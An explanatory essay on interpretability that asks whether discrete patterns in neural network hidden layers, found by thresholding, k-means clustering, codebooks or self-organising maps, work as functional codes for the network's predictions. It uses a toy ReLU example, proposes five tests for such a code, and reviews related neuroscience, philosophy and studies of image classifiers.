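# Can discrete hidden-layer activation patterns serve as functional codes for a neural network's predictions?

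## What is a hidden-layer activation pattern, and how is it made discrete?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the arithmetic in each layer until the outputs are right often enough. Because nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, researchers study the numbers inside a trained network to learn how it arrives at its outputs. These numbers vary continuously, and a single layer can produce thousands of them, so several research groups have sorted them into a finite set of patterns, much as a linguist sorts the continuous sounds of speech into a few dozen phonemes. The patterns often correlate with the network's outputs. Some researchers have proposed that they work as codes, meaning that the network sorts its inputs into a limited set of internal states and computes its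 output from those states.

The layers between a network's input and output are called hidden layers, and each consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. In much of the work on discrete patterns, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A unit is on if its output is above zero and off if its output is zero. For an input x, the outputs of all the units in one hidden layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector, h(x).

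The last layer turns the final activation vector into output scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class.

A network's prediction can differ from the true label, which is the correct answer for that input. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) deliberately produced this mismatch by training a small image classifier on pictures of cats and dogs, most of which had an added coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. The classifier was right on 96.5% of test images of that kind, but on only 54% once the patch colours were random, because it had learned the patches. It will usually predict "cat" for a dog with a red patch. On such images, a hidden pattern that followed the patch would match the predictions, while one that followed the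 animal would match only the labels. Anyone explaining how a network produces its output therefore has to check the explanation against the predictions.

To make an activation vector h discrete, we choose a rule that gives every possible vector one label from a finite list. We call the rule a code map, q, and the label a discrete pattern, c, so c = q(h). Many different vectors get the same label, so a code map always loses information. Which information it loses depends on the rule, and there are three main ways to build one.

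### Thresholding: which units are on

The simplest code map produces an on/off pattern, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A layer of five units might give 10110 for some input. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020) define the pattern this way for ReLU networks in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*.

A small example shows what information the on/off pattern keeps. The network has one input number, x, and one hidden layer with two units, h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(2 − x). It predicts class A if the score s = h1 − h2 is positive and class B otherwise.

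| x | h1 | h2 | On/off pattern | Score s | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 3 | 01 | −3 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11 | −1 | B |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 11 | +1 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 | +3 | A |

Pattern 01 settles the prediction. It occurs whenever x is zero or less; h1 is then zero, the score is just −h2, and that is never above −2. Pattern 10 settles it too, in favour of A. Pattern 11 covers everything between 0 and 2, where the score is x − (2 − x) = 2x − 2, and this changes sign at x = 1. Someone who knows only that the pattern is 11 cannot tell which class the network predicts. The fourth combination, 00, never occurs, because no number is both at most 0 and at least 2. (*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) allows for such empty patterns in larger networks as well.)

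The pattern's fidelity is the share of inputs whose prediction can be correctly inferred from the pattern alone. It is three in four on these four inputs, because the best guess for 11 is right once and wrong once. Craighero and colleagues call a pattern unstable if a boundary between two predictions runs through it, as with 11, and stable otherwise, as with 01 and 10. They suggest testing whether a network is more confident on inputs with stable patterns. The toy network is more confident on them, since its score is at least 2 away from zero under 01 and 10 but always less than 2 away under 11.

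*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each unit's output into a sign and a magnitude, and thresholding keeps only the sign. This loses nothing when a ReLU unit is off, because its output is exactly zero, but when the unit is on, thresholding records only that it is on. At x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, the discarded information includes which of the two units has the larger output, and this network's prediction depends only on that. *The Sign Code* also points out that modern networks rarely use ReLU. Common replacements such as GELU and SiLU are smooth curves that let small negative values through. Their outputs still have a sign, so thresholding still works, but it now discards the size of negative outputs as well as positive ones.

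The set of possible patterns is finite but can be enormous. Two units allow four on/off patterns, ten allow 1,024, and a hundred allow more than 10^30. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, recorded the on/off pattern across all layers of image classifiers and found that, in well-trained networks, almost every training image had a unique pattern. A unique pattern identifies an image but doesn't group it with others. To form groups, He and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm, k-means, on the on/off patterns. Running it on the activation vectors is more direct.

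### Nearest prototype: k-means

A prototype is a vector that stands for a whole group of activation vectors, typically their mean. Given K prototypes, the code map gives each activation vector the number of the prototype closest to it. The k-means algorithm finds the prototypes from a stock of recorded activation vectors:

1. Choose K, and place K starting prototypes, for instance on K of the recorded vectors.
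2. Assign every recorded vector to its nearest prototype.
3. Move each prototype to the mean of the vectors now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes its assignment.

The inputs whose vectors share a prototype at the end form a cluster. No round can increase the sum of squared distances between the vectors and their prototypes, so the procedure always halts, but it may not halt at the best grouping. In the toy network, with K = 2 and the four activation vectors in the table, changing only the starting prototypes changes the result. Starting from the vectors for x = −1 and x = 3, k-means ends with −1 and 0.5 in one cluster and 1.5 and 3 in the other, which matches the predictions exactly and gives a total squared distance of 2.5. Starting from the vectors for x = −1 and x = 0.5, it ends with −1 alone and the other three inputs together, at a total of about 4.3, and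 the larger cluster mixes A with B.

The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest total. Kroeger and Bindschaedler use ten random restarts, with a seeding rule (k-means++) that tends to spread the starting prototypes apart. They cluster the activation vectors separately for each of several layers, then assign each new input to the nearest prototype in each layer. They call the resulting sequence of cluster numbers, such as 2→5→1, the input's cluster path.

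The analyst also has to choose K, the number of clusters. Minimizing total distance is not enough to settle the choice, because more clusters always allow a smaller total, down to zero when every input has its own cluster. Kroeger and Bindschaedler try a range of values and take the smallest K at which the path's fidelity stops improving appreciably while the number of possible paths stays modest. This is sensible if the aim is a short description of the network's behaviour. However, the fidelity of the final patterns is then partly a product of the search, which matters if it is later presented as a discovery about the network.

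Clustering discards a vector's position within its cluster. In the better of the two groupings above, x = −1 and x = 0.5 get the same label although their scores are −3 and −1. k-means also groups vectors by distance alone, without considering the output, so it can separate two inputs because of a large difference that has no effect on any later layer, or group two inputs despite a small difference that flips the prediction.

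### A codebook inside the network

Thresholding and k-means label activations without changing how the network runs, so later layers can still use whatever the label omits. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) instead builds the code map into the network. Its codebook is a list of vectors, called codes, each with as many entries as the activation vector. On every run, the network compares the activation vector with each code by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. It then replaces the activation vector with the sum of the k most similar codes. The discrete pattern is the set of codes chosen.

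Tamkin and colleagues learn the codes by adding codebooks to a trained network and training it further on its original task, with a penalty that keeps the chosen codes close to the vectors they replace. The rest of the network adapts at the same time.

In the toy network, a codebook with the two codes (0, 2) and (2, 0), using one code per input, would turn the four activation vectors into (0, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 0). The scores would become −2, −2, +2 and +2. All four predictions would stay the same, but the difference between a narrow B and a clear B would be permanently lost. The better of the two k-means groupings also gave x = −1 and x = 0.5 a single label, but it left the network's scores at −3 and −1.

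This makes codebook networks attractive to study, because no detail beyond the label can pass through the codebook. However, in the transformers that Tamkin and colleagues used (the type of network behind most language models), each block adds its result to a running total, and the codebook acts on what the block adds, so information already in the total can bypass any one codebook. Adding codebooks also produces a different network. In a language model with 410 million parameters, choosing eight codes at a time lowered the accuracy of next-word-piece predictions from 50.5% to 46.7%. Because such a network was forced to use discrete codes, evidence that it runs on them applies to ordinary networks only with further argument.

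### Clusters of inputs and groups of neurons

The word "cluster" can mean a group of inputs or a group of units. The recorded activations form a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit. The k-means procedure above groups the rows, while other research groups the columns. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly rank among the most influential on the same prompts. One community they found has six neurons spread over six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an".

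That finding is about parts of the network, and evidence that a group of neurons carries out a function does not show that a cluster of inputs serves as a code. An input falls into exactly one k-means cluster at a given layer, but several neuron communities may process it at once, and a neuron can be on in any number of discrete patterns. The columns being grouped need not be neurons. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder (a helper network) has learned to pick out of the activation vectors, and warns that these groups are "not clusters of examples".

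### From pattern to code

Lee and Vijayan (2022) claim in *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models* that such clusters serve as codes. A classifier maps a vast range of inputs onto a small number of classes through a series of similar blocks, so they suggest that each block may also map many inputs to one internal code. Each layer would then have a finite number of codes that recur across inputs. If every input had its own code, they argue, the network would be a memory and could not generalise to new inputs. Using a method related to k-means, they report hidden-layer patterns that correlate with the classes of the inputs and with the networks' predictions, and they call these patterns functional codes.

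The argument from generalisation cannot apply to every code map, because the classifiers that He and colleagues examined gave nearly every training image its own on/off pattern and still did well on new images. If functional codes exist in Lee and Vijayan's sense, finding them requires a coarser map than thresholding every hidden unit in the network. It would then be unclear whether the coarser groups reflect how the network works or only the choice of map.

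A pattern will often correlate with the network's predictions whether or not the later layers respond to the distinction it draws, because the researcher computes the pattern from the same h(x) that the network uses to compute its prediction. As Göring and colleagues write, "informative does not mean causal". Tamkin and colleagues likewise treat associations between codes and inputs as hypotheses that only an intervention, a change made to the activations during a run, can test.

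Adding a third hidden unit to the toy network illustrates the gap. The unit is h3 = ReLU(x − 1), and its weight in the score is zero. It is on exactly when x is greater than 1, which is exactly when the network predicts A. The on/off patterns for the four inputs become 010, 110, 111 and 101. Each pattern now corresponds to a single prediction for every x, so fidelity rises to 100%. h3 resolves the ambiguous case, but because its weight is zero, deleting it would not change any output.

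## What must be true of a pattern before it counts as a functional code?

A hidden unit with zero weight has a close counterpart in neuroscience. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) imagine two neurons in a brain area that processes visual motion, both responding identically to every stimulus. One of them has no axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signal to other cells. An experimenter recording from the two would find the same information in each, but only the neuron with an axon can affect what the animal does. They write that if the other neuron represents anything, it does so only for the experimenter.

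### Codes and readers in neuroscience

deCharms and Zador conclude that a neural representation needs both content, the information a signal carries, and function, the effect the signal has on cognition or behaviour. The effect also limits the content. They describe a neuron tuned to complex features of sound, in an animal that is asleep. During sleep the neuron's signal does only one thing, which is to trigger a startle at any loud noise. An experimenter could still decode a great deal about the sound, but for the sleeping animal the signal indicates only that a loud noise has begun. In a neural network, the later layers take the place of the rest of the animal. A hidden pattern might differ between spaniels and terriers, but if the later layers respond only to the difference between cats and dogs, the breed is information for the researcher alone.

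To establish function, deCharms and Zador first require a correlation between signal and behaviour, then a perturbation test, in which the experimenter blocks the signal or inserts it artificially and checks whether behaviour changes. Correlation can distinguish the two neurons if each has its own random noise, because only the connected neuron's noise will show up in behaviour. If even the noise is identical, only perturbation can distinguish them. Perturbation is also needed for the idle third unit in the toy network, because h3 always equals ReLU(h1 − 1) and no recording will show it varying independently of h1. The zero weight is easy to see in such a small network, but in a deep one a unit's influence runs through many later units, so inspecting a single weight isn't enough to tell whether the unit affects the prediction.

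Perturbation can also mislead. deCharms and Zador describe a hypothetical pacemaker neuron that always fires ten times a second and keeps a circuit synchronised. The circuit fails without it, yet its firing carries no information about the stimulus or the response. The equivalent in the toy network would be a unit that outputs 1 for every input, with a weight of 3 in the score and a constant of −3 to cancel it. Deleting that unit lowers every score by 3 and makes all four predictions B, even though the unit cannot be a code for anything because its state never varies.

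Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior*, include both requirements when they define the neural code as the features of neural activity that carry sensory information the animal uses to drive its behaviour. They look for features where information about the stimulus intersects with information about the animal's choice. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) quantify that intersection in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*. No statistic of this sort could exclude h3, because h3's on/off state matches the prediction for every x. Panzeri and colleagues use interventions to decide whether a feature is part of the code. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* uses the term "candidate code" for a code with plausible correlations but no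 demonstrated causal role.

Romain Brette objects to describing the brain in terms of coding. His paper *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) drew dozens of commentaries. One of his main premises, set out in *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, is that information makes sense only relative to a particular observer. When a neuroscientist says that a neuron encodes the direction of motion, the observer is usually the neuroscientist, who knows what was on the screen. In *Neural coding* (2019), his reply to the commentators, Brette adds that the metaphor brings with it a "bureaucratic model" in which spikes report objective facts about the world to the brain. He reports that most commentators agreed that scientists often misuse the metaphor but disagreed about what follows from this. One commentary, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), argues more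 narrowly that coding is an insufficient guide for building a system that must learn to reach goals in a changing environment.

Brette's premise about observers is a weaker objection to codes in artificial networks than to codes in brains. Under this premise, anyone who claims to have found a code must identify its observer. This is easy in a feedforward network, where the observer is the rest of the network, a known function from the activation vector to the output. The objection still holds against a researcher who only trains a decoder on the hidden layer and reads the prediction off it.

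### Clusters as vehicles of content

Philosophers distinguish a content from its vehicle, the state that carries it, much as a word's meaning differs from the ink. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, asks for explicitness about what the vehicles in a neural network are, and uses his answer to argue that such networks represent things. His doctoral thesis gives a long version of the argument. There, Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, proposes that the vehicles are clusters in the space of a hidden layer's possible activation vectors. The argument runs as follows:

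1. A trained network often classifies inputs correctly that it never met in training, and this calls for an explanation.
2. The weights cannot supply one that covers more than a single network, because networks trained on the same task usually end up with quite different weights.
3. Training tends to draw activation vectors into clusters, and the vectors of new inputs often land in clusters that already exist.
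4. The next layer treats nearby vectors similarly, so a new input in an old cluster gets the same processing as the old inputs there.
5. Unless by luck, that processing gives the right answer only if the new input shares some property with the old ones that matters for the task. The cluster represents that property.

One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a 1980s network that assigned phonemes to its inputs. It was trained to output individual phonemes, but its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants. On his account, a cluster can also misrepresent a new input that falls within it but lacks the property the cluster represents.

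Shea's proposal has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, the cluster centres are basic and every activation vector is a blend of them, which leaves a continuum of states. In the stronger one, all the vectors in a cluster count as the same state, just as a digital circuit treats every voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts as a 0. Only the stronger version yields a finite set of codes. Shea concedes that the analogy with the circuit is inexact, because a vector's position within its cluster may matter to later layers. If it does, a second, finer level of description is needed to capture it.

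He also raises the main objection to singling out clusters, which is that a network might organise its activations in some other way that researchers find harder to see. He answers that, whatever the weights, only proximity guarantees similar treatment by the next layer. That is true, but it shows only that distance in activation space matters to the next layer, and leaves open whether the divisions between clusters matter too. In the toy network, x = 0.99 and x = 1.01 give almost the same activation vector and similar scores, −0.02 and +0.02, but different predictions. Proximity would also guarantee similar treatment if the vectors were spread evenly, with no clusters.

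### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) derives three criteria from the idea that a representation should help explain why a system succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails. The activation vectors must carry information about some property of the input, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for a vector to misrepresent the property. These criteria are appealing because each can be tested with an experiment. Harding presents them as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

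To test whether activation vectors carry information about a property, an experimenter trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the vector, and checks its predictions on new inputs. Accurate predictions show that the vectors carry the information and that some decoder could extract it.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, the experimenter removes some of that information from the vector, leaves the rest roughly intact, and checks whether performance degrades "in an expected way". Suppose a language model has read "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural brings them to 50% each, the model was using it. If the probabilities move to "was" and "were" instead, performance also drops, but this isn't evidence that the model was using information about number.

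Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because its activation signals that "waltzes" is a verb. Editing the activation to signal a noun should then raise the model's estimate of the probability that the sentence is grammatical.

In practice, it is difficult to make the intended change while leaving everything else as it was. Harding grants that nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property, and suggests comparing the intended change with random changes of the same size. If two properties always occur together, it may be indeterminate which one the vector represents.

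The sharpest disagreement concerns error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts an information condition nearly identical to Harding's and a close relative of the use condition, but rejects the third criterion because representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. It also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a chosen task, which may suit a particular application but which a general account should avoid. By contrast, *Use and usability* (2026) points out that statistical dependence alone gives no ground for calling an internal state mistaken. A person wearing prism glasses reaches to the left for an object that is on the right, even though their internal state carries exactly as much information about the object as anyone else's.

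Much of this dispute doesn't matter for functional codes, because they need to explain the network's prediction, and a code can match that prediction even when the prediction is wrong about the world. In Kroeger and Bindschaedler's classifier, which relies on colored patches, a cluster that grouped red-patched dogs with cats would misrepresent the animals but still match the prediction. A pattern therefore doesn't also need to be capable of error to count as a functional code, though a network's errors help distinguish a code for the prediction from a code for the label.

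### Five tests

These arguments yield five tests for a discrete pattern:

1. Recurrence: the pattern appears on many different inputs, including inputs that played no part in finding it.
2. Information: knowing the pattern reduces uncertainty about the prediction.
3. Sufficiency: knowing the pattern removes that uncertainty altogether.
4. Intervention: changing the activation from one pattern to another changes the prediction as the code implies.
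5. Comparison: the pattern explains more than a continuous description of the same activations would, or a different way of dividing them up.

Researchers can test for recurrence, information and sufficiency using recordings alone. Passing the information test supports the claim that a pattern predicts the output, and passing the sufficiency test supports the claim that it determines the output. The claim that the network uses the pattern requires the intervention test, and the claim that it uses the pattern as a discrete code also requires the comparison. A pattern that fails the sufficiency test can still be in use as a partial code if later layers respond to it together with finer detail in the vector.

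The recurrence requirement comes from Shea's argument about new inputs. Its simplest measure is the share of new inputs whose pattern already appeared among the inputs used to build the code map. Fidelity figures mean little without recurrence, because a pattern that occurs once has only one prediction attached to it. If every recorded input has its own pattern, fidelity on the recorded set is 100% whatever the network does. The whole-network on/off patterns that He and colleagues recorded were close to that extreme. Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, makes a related complaint that neuroscientists, by judging codes on how faithfully they represent sensory information, have favoured codes that distinguish stimuli over codes that generalise.

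### Measuring what a pattern leaves out

Write Y for the prediction and C for the discrete pattern. Fidelity, with the commonest prediction for each pattern as the guess, is then:

F = Σ P(c) · max P(y | c)

The sum is over the patterns c, and the maximum is over the possible predictions y. Fidelity should be compared with a baseline, because it can be high even when the code doesn't distinguish between inputs. If a network predicts "dog" for 90% of its inputs, a code that assigns every input the same pattern has a fidelity of 90%.

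Entropy avoids this problem. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the prediction before anyone looks at the pattern, in bits: one bit for two equally likely classes, and about 0.47 when the split is 90 to 10. The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once the pattern is known:

H(Y | C) = Σ P(c) · H(Y | C = c)

The difference between the two, H(Y) − H(Y | C), is the mutual information I(Y; C). It measures how many bits of information the pattern carries about the prediction. In the 90-to-10 case, a constant label correctly scores zero bits.

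For an artificial network, H(Y | C) is the information about the prediction that the code map discards when it converts the activation vector h into a pattern. The later layers compute the prediction from h alone, so H(Y | h) = 0. The vector therefore carries all H(Y) bits, and the pattern carries H(Y) − H(Y | C) of them. H(Y | h) = 0 is not guaranteed for recordings from an animal's brain, which cover only part of what drives the animal, or for recordings of a single word position in a transformer, since later blocks also draw on the other positions.

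The toy network predicts A for two inputs and B for the other two. The four inputs are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Patterns 01 and 10 leave no uncertainty about the prediction. Pattern 11 covers half the inputs and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so H(Y | C) = ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. The table compares this code map with others for the same inputs, in the order x = −1, 0.5, 1.5, 3.

| Code map | Patterns | Fidelity | Bits carried | Bits left out |
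|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label for everything | a, a, a, a | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| k-means, worse start | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 3/4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| On/off, two units | 01, 11, 11, 10 | 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k-means, better start | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On/off, with the idle third unit | 010, 110, 111, 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The worse k-means grouping and the two-unit on/off pattern have the same fidelity but different conditional entropies, H(Y | C). The on/off pattern determines the prediction for half the inputs, while the k-means grouping determines it for only a quarter. Fidelity misses this difference because it measures only how often the best guess is right. A fidelity of 1 is equivalent to a conditional entropy of zero, and the error rate 1 − F is at most half of H(Y | C).

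Fidelity and conditional entropy both depend on the inputs as well as the network. If x were spread evenly between −10 and 10, pattern 11 would cover only a tenth of the inputs, fidelity would rise to 95% and conditional entropy would fall to 0.1 bits, with no change to the network. Both measures also look better than they should when there are many patterns but few recordings, because the few recordings of a rare pattern can all share the same prediction by chance. The remedy is to use one set of inputs to assign a prediction to each pattern and another to test those predictions.

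### Why perfect fidelity does not show use

The code maps in the last two rows of the table have perfect fidelity. Both give the right prediction for every x, not just these four inputs. But neither result shows that the network uses the patterns to compute its predictions.

Intervening on the idle unit, h3, can change the pattern without changing the prediction. At x = 1.5 the pattern is 111 and the network predicts A. Setting h3 to zero changes the pattern to 110, which always goes with B on ordinary inputs, but the network still predicts A. Swapping the values of h1 and h2 at x = 1.5 instead changes the prediction to B and leaves the pattern at 111. So the pattern determines the prediction only across the activation vectors that real inputs produce, where h3 happens to vary with h1 and h2. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that carrying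 information, as tree rings do about a tree's age, is not enough to make a state a representation in its sense. The state must also enter into operations that are sensitive to what it is about.

A more general reason to distrust fidelity is that every hidden layer of every classifier has a code map with 100% fidelity. This map labels each activation vector with the prediction that the remaining layers would compute from it, so it has one pattern per class. The same construction works in an untrained network and even on the raw input. Someone who searches widely enough among code maps can therefore always find one with high fidelity, so high fidelity is informative only when the map is simple and the researcher chose it without looking at the predictions.

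The better k-means grouping is a code map of this kind. Its two prototypes are (0.25, 2.25) and (2.25, 0.25), so the boundary between the groups is the line h1 = h2, where the score also changes sign. In this small symmetrical case, k-means therefore recovers the network's decision boundary without using the predictions. The grouping also passes the intervention test, because moving an activation vector flips the prediction exactly when the vector crosses that line.

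The discrete description has no advantage over saying that the network compares h1 with h2. The continuous description gives the same predictions and also gives the scores, which are evenly spaced at −3, −1, +1 and +3, with no abrupt change between the clusters. In Shea's digital circuit, by contrast, 0.2 volts and 1.1 volts have the same effect on the next component, while a small step past the threshold has a large effect. Similarly, if a hidden layer uses a discrete code, the output scores should vary little within a pattern and jump between patterns. The test should use scores rather than predictions because choosing the highest score makes every classifier's prediction jump somewhere, however smoothly the hidden layers behave.

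The rival code can also be discrete. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) considers whether single neurons or directions in activation space are the fundamental units of a network, and proposes polytopes, the regions within which a network computes a single linear function. Polytopes, k-means clusters and a codebook can all partition the same activations, and all may predict the output well. Two-class tasks are poor tests for choosing among them. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* makes a similar point about brains, noting that it can be hard to determine which of several codes is in use when an experiment requires only one bit. A task with a thousand classes gives rival partitions more chances to differ in their predictions.

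A discrete code could also be a better description than a continuous one for the reason Shea had in mind when he passed over the weights. Two networks trained on the same task may share no weights and have no individual units with the same role. If both sorted their inputs into the same groups, and interventions showed that both depended on those groups, the discrete description would capture what the networks have in common, which a separate continuous description of each would miss.

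## What did the studies that proposed functional codes find?

The proposal that hidden-layer patterns work as functional codes rests on two studies of image classifiers by Lee and Vijayan. In the first (2022, revised 2023), they gave each image a position on a map of a layer's activations. The second, *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning* (2024), looked for discrete codes in separate parts of an image, using convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

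### Turning a layer into a map

A convolutional layer slides many small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. For an image of standard size, the last block of ResNet18, a small and widely used network, outputs 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 numbers, or 25,088 numbers in all.

To sort hidden-layer activations into patterns, Lee and Vijayan used a self-organising map, or SOM, in their first study. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (2023), which uses the same tool to look for human concepts in hidden layers, describes a typical SOM as a rectangular grid of units that all receive the same input. These map units are not neurons of the network under study. Each one holds a weight vector of the same length as the input, which serves as a prototype. Training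 goes as follows:

1. Take the activation vector v of one image.
2. Find the map unit whose weight vector is closest to v. This is the best-matching unit, b.
3. Move b's weight vector towards v. Move the weight vectors of b's neighbours on the grid towards v as well, by less the further they are from b.
4. Repeat with the other images, gradually shrinking both the steps and the neighbourhood.

In its standard form, the update for map unit i is:

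w_i ← w_i + α · g(i, b) · (v − w_i)

Here α is the step size. The factor g(i, b) equals 1 for the best-matching unit and falls towards 0 with distance from it on the grid, usually along a bell curve.

Suppose a map has three units in a row, with weight vectors (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and the toy network from earlier produces the activation vector (0, 3) for the input x = −1. The first map unit is closest to (0, 3), so it is the best match. Let α be 0.5, and let g be 1 for the best match, 0.5 for a map unit one step away and 0 beyond that. The first weight vector moves halfway to (0, 3) and becomes (0, 2.5). The second moves a quarter of the way and becomes (0.75, 1.5), and the third doesn't change. A similar update in k-means would have moved only the first.

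Because training also updates a unit's neighbours, adjacent map units end up with similar weight vectors, and distance on the grid roughly reflects distance between activation vectors. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so clusters 12 and 13 are no more likely to be similar than any other pair.

After training, the map works as a nearest-prototype code map, in which the discrete pattern for a new image is its best-matching unit. There are only as many patterns as units the researcher put on the grid, so the activations of any hidden layer "can be mapped onto a finite number of patterns", in the abstract's words. Whether those patterns are associated with anything the network does is an empirical question.

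### Where the images landed

Lee and Vijayan used these maps and found that hidden-layer patterns correlated with the networks' predictions. Images of the same class tended to map to nearby units, and they were closer together in deep layers than in shallow ones.

The grouping is a real feature of the networks' activations, since a SOM never receives the class labels and so cannot fit them. Some grouping would appear in any layer because photographs of the same kind of thing look alike. That resemblance has a harder time explaining why the groups tighten with depth, which fits the usual picture of a classifier, in which later layers bring together inputs that should get the same answer.

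The map result is weaker evidence for a *discrete* code. Images of the same class landed near each other rather than on a single map unit, and two adjacent units are two different patterns. This is consistent with each class having several codes, but also with the layer arranging images along a continuum, where classes shade into one another and the map imposes a grid on them. The finding depends on grid distance, which is a continuous sort of measurement.

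The study also found that misclassified images tended to lie further from the centre of their label's images on the map than correctly classified ones. At first sight, this is what a functional code would produce. If a network mistakes a photograph of a leopard for a jaguar, and the hidden pattern follows the prediction, the photograph should land among the jaguars, far from the leopards.

However, the leopard's activations could also lie far from the centre of its labelled class because the image is unusual. If the leopard is half hidden behind a branch or badly lit, this could both cause the network's error and put the activations far from those of other leopards, and quite possibly far from those of jaguars too. The distance to the centre of the class that the network *predicted* would distinguish the two explanations. It should be small if the pattern follows the prediction, but need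 not be if the image is simply strange.

### Attacking the images

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, usually too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a network give a wrong answer. Perturbed images are useful here because the network's prediction changes even though the image hardly does.

Lee and Vijayan used adversarial inputs to study how a perturbation spreads through a network's internal representations. Such inputs can also test whether the codes fix the prediction. If a pattern fixes the prediction, every image whose prediction changed must have moved to a different map unit. That movement isn't enough evidence on its own, because an image can also move between units that go with the same class. A layer's average distance would mix these moves with moves to units that go with another class. An image-by-image comparison would show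 whether each attacked image lands where the unaltered images of its new class land.

### From whole images to symbols

The second study changes almost every step of the method. It starts from four assumptions about what Lee and Vijayan call symbols, the network's own abstract codes, which people need not be able to recognise as anything. They assume that a layer encodes each symbol across many feature maps together, that symbols are local to a part of the image, and that there are far fewer symbols than possible activation vectors. The remaining assumption says how a symbol relates to an activation vector:

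H = S + ε

In the equation H = S + ε, H is the activation vector, S is the nearest symbol and ε is the residual. The study does not test the equation, which always holds because any vector equals any prototype plus some residual. It is informative about the network only if the residual has little effect on what the later layers do.

A photograph labelled "tiger" may also contain a river and some trees, which produce activations of their own. ImageNet's labels don't say where the tiger is. So the method first has to find the object:

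1. Take 78 ImageNet classes from broad categories such as fish, dogs, trucks and fungi, with 200 training images for each class. Keep the images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Ask a segmentation model, which outlines objects in pictures, to find the thing that the network predicted. Crop the image around it in five slightly different sizes, and give the crops back to the network. Keep the region only if the original answer turns up again among the five new ones.
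3. In each of four layers, take the activations that correspond to the region and pool them into a grid of 3 by 3 cells. Each cell yields one vector with an entry per feature map, so a region yields nine vectors. In the last block of ResNet18, each has 512 entries.
4. Discard the vectors whose values are all low, because otherwise the most prominent cluster would be the one around zero.
5. Compress the remaining vectors to three numbers each with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and cluster the results with X-means, a version of k-means that picks the number of clusters itself. Each cluster centre is a symbol.

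The networks were ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG19 and DenseNet121. X-means could return at most 1,000 symbols per layer, and it found between 837 and 1,000.

### Reading a class off the symbols

To connect symbols with classes, Lee and Vijayan built a look-up table for each layer, with a row for every symbol and a column for each of the 78 classes. Whenever a symbol occurred in a region from an image of some class, they added one to the corresponding entry. They then converted each row of counts into probabilities with the softmax function:

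P(class j | symbol i) = e^count(i, j) / Σ e^count(i, k)

The sum runs over all 78 classes k. To classify a new region, they looked up its nine symbols, averaged the nine sets of probabilities and chose the class with the highest average.

Applying softmax to raw counts exaggerates the differences between classes. For example, if a symbol occurred 12 times with tigers, 9 times with leopards and never with anything else, tigers make up 57% of its occurrences, but softmax gives them a probability of about 95%, because e^12 is about twenty times e^9. With larger counts, the leading class gets almost all of the probability. The prediction for the region is therefore in effect a vote among nine symbols, each counted for the class it has occurred with most often.

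In the last of the four layers, this procedure found the right label for about 80% of the test regions. It did much worse in earlier layers, but still clearly better than guessing, which would be right 1.3% of the time (1 in 78). Lee and Vijayan warn against comparing these figures with the networks' own accuracy, because the networks had to choose among 1,000 classes.

An accuracy of 80% shows that the symbols carry a good deal of information about the class. Each category contains six classes, so symbols that identified only the category, such as "dog" or "truck", would allow a correct guess about one time in six. If the 78 classes are equally common, the label has an entropy of about 6.3 bits. By Fano's inequality, a standard bound, a 20% error rate leaves at most about 2 of those bits undetermined, so the nine symbols together must carry at least 4.3 bits.

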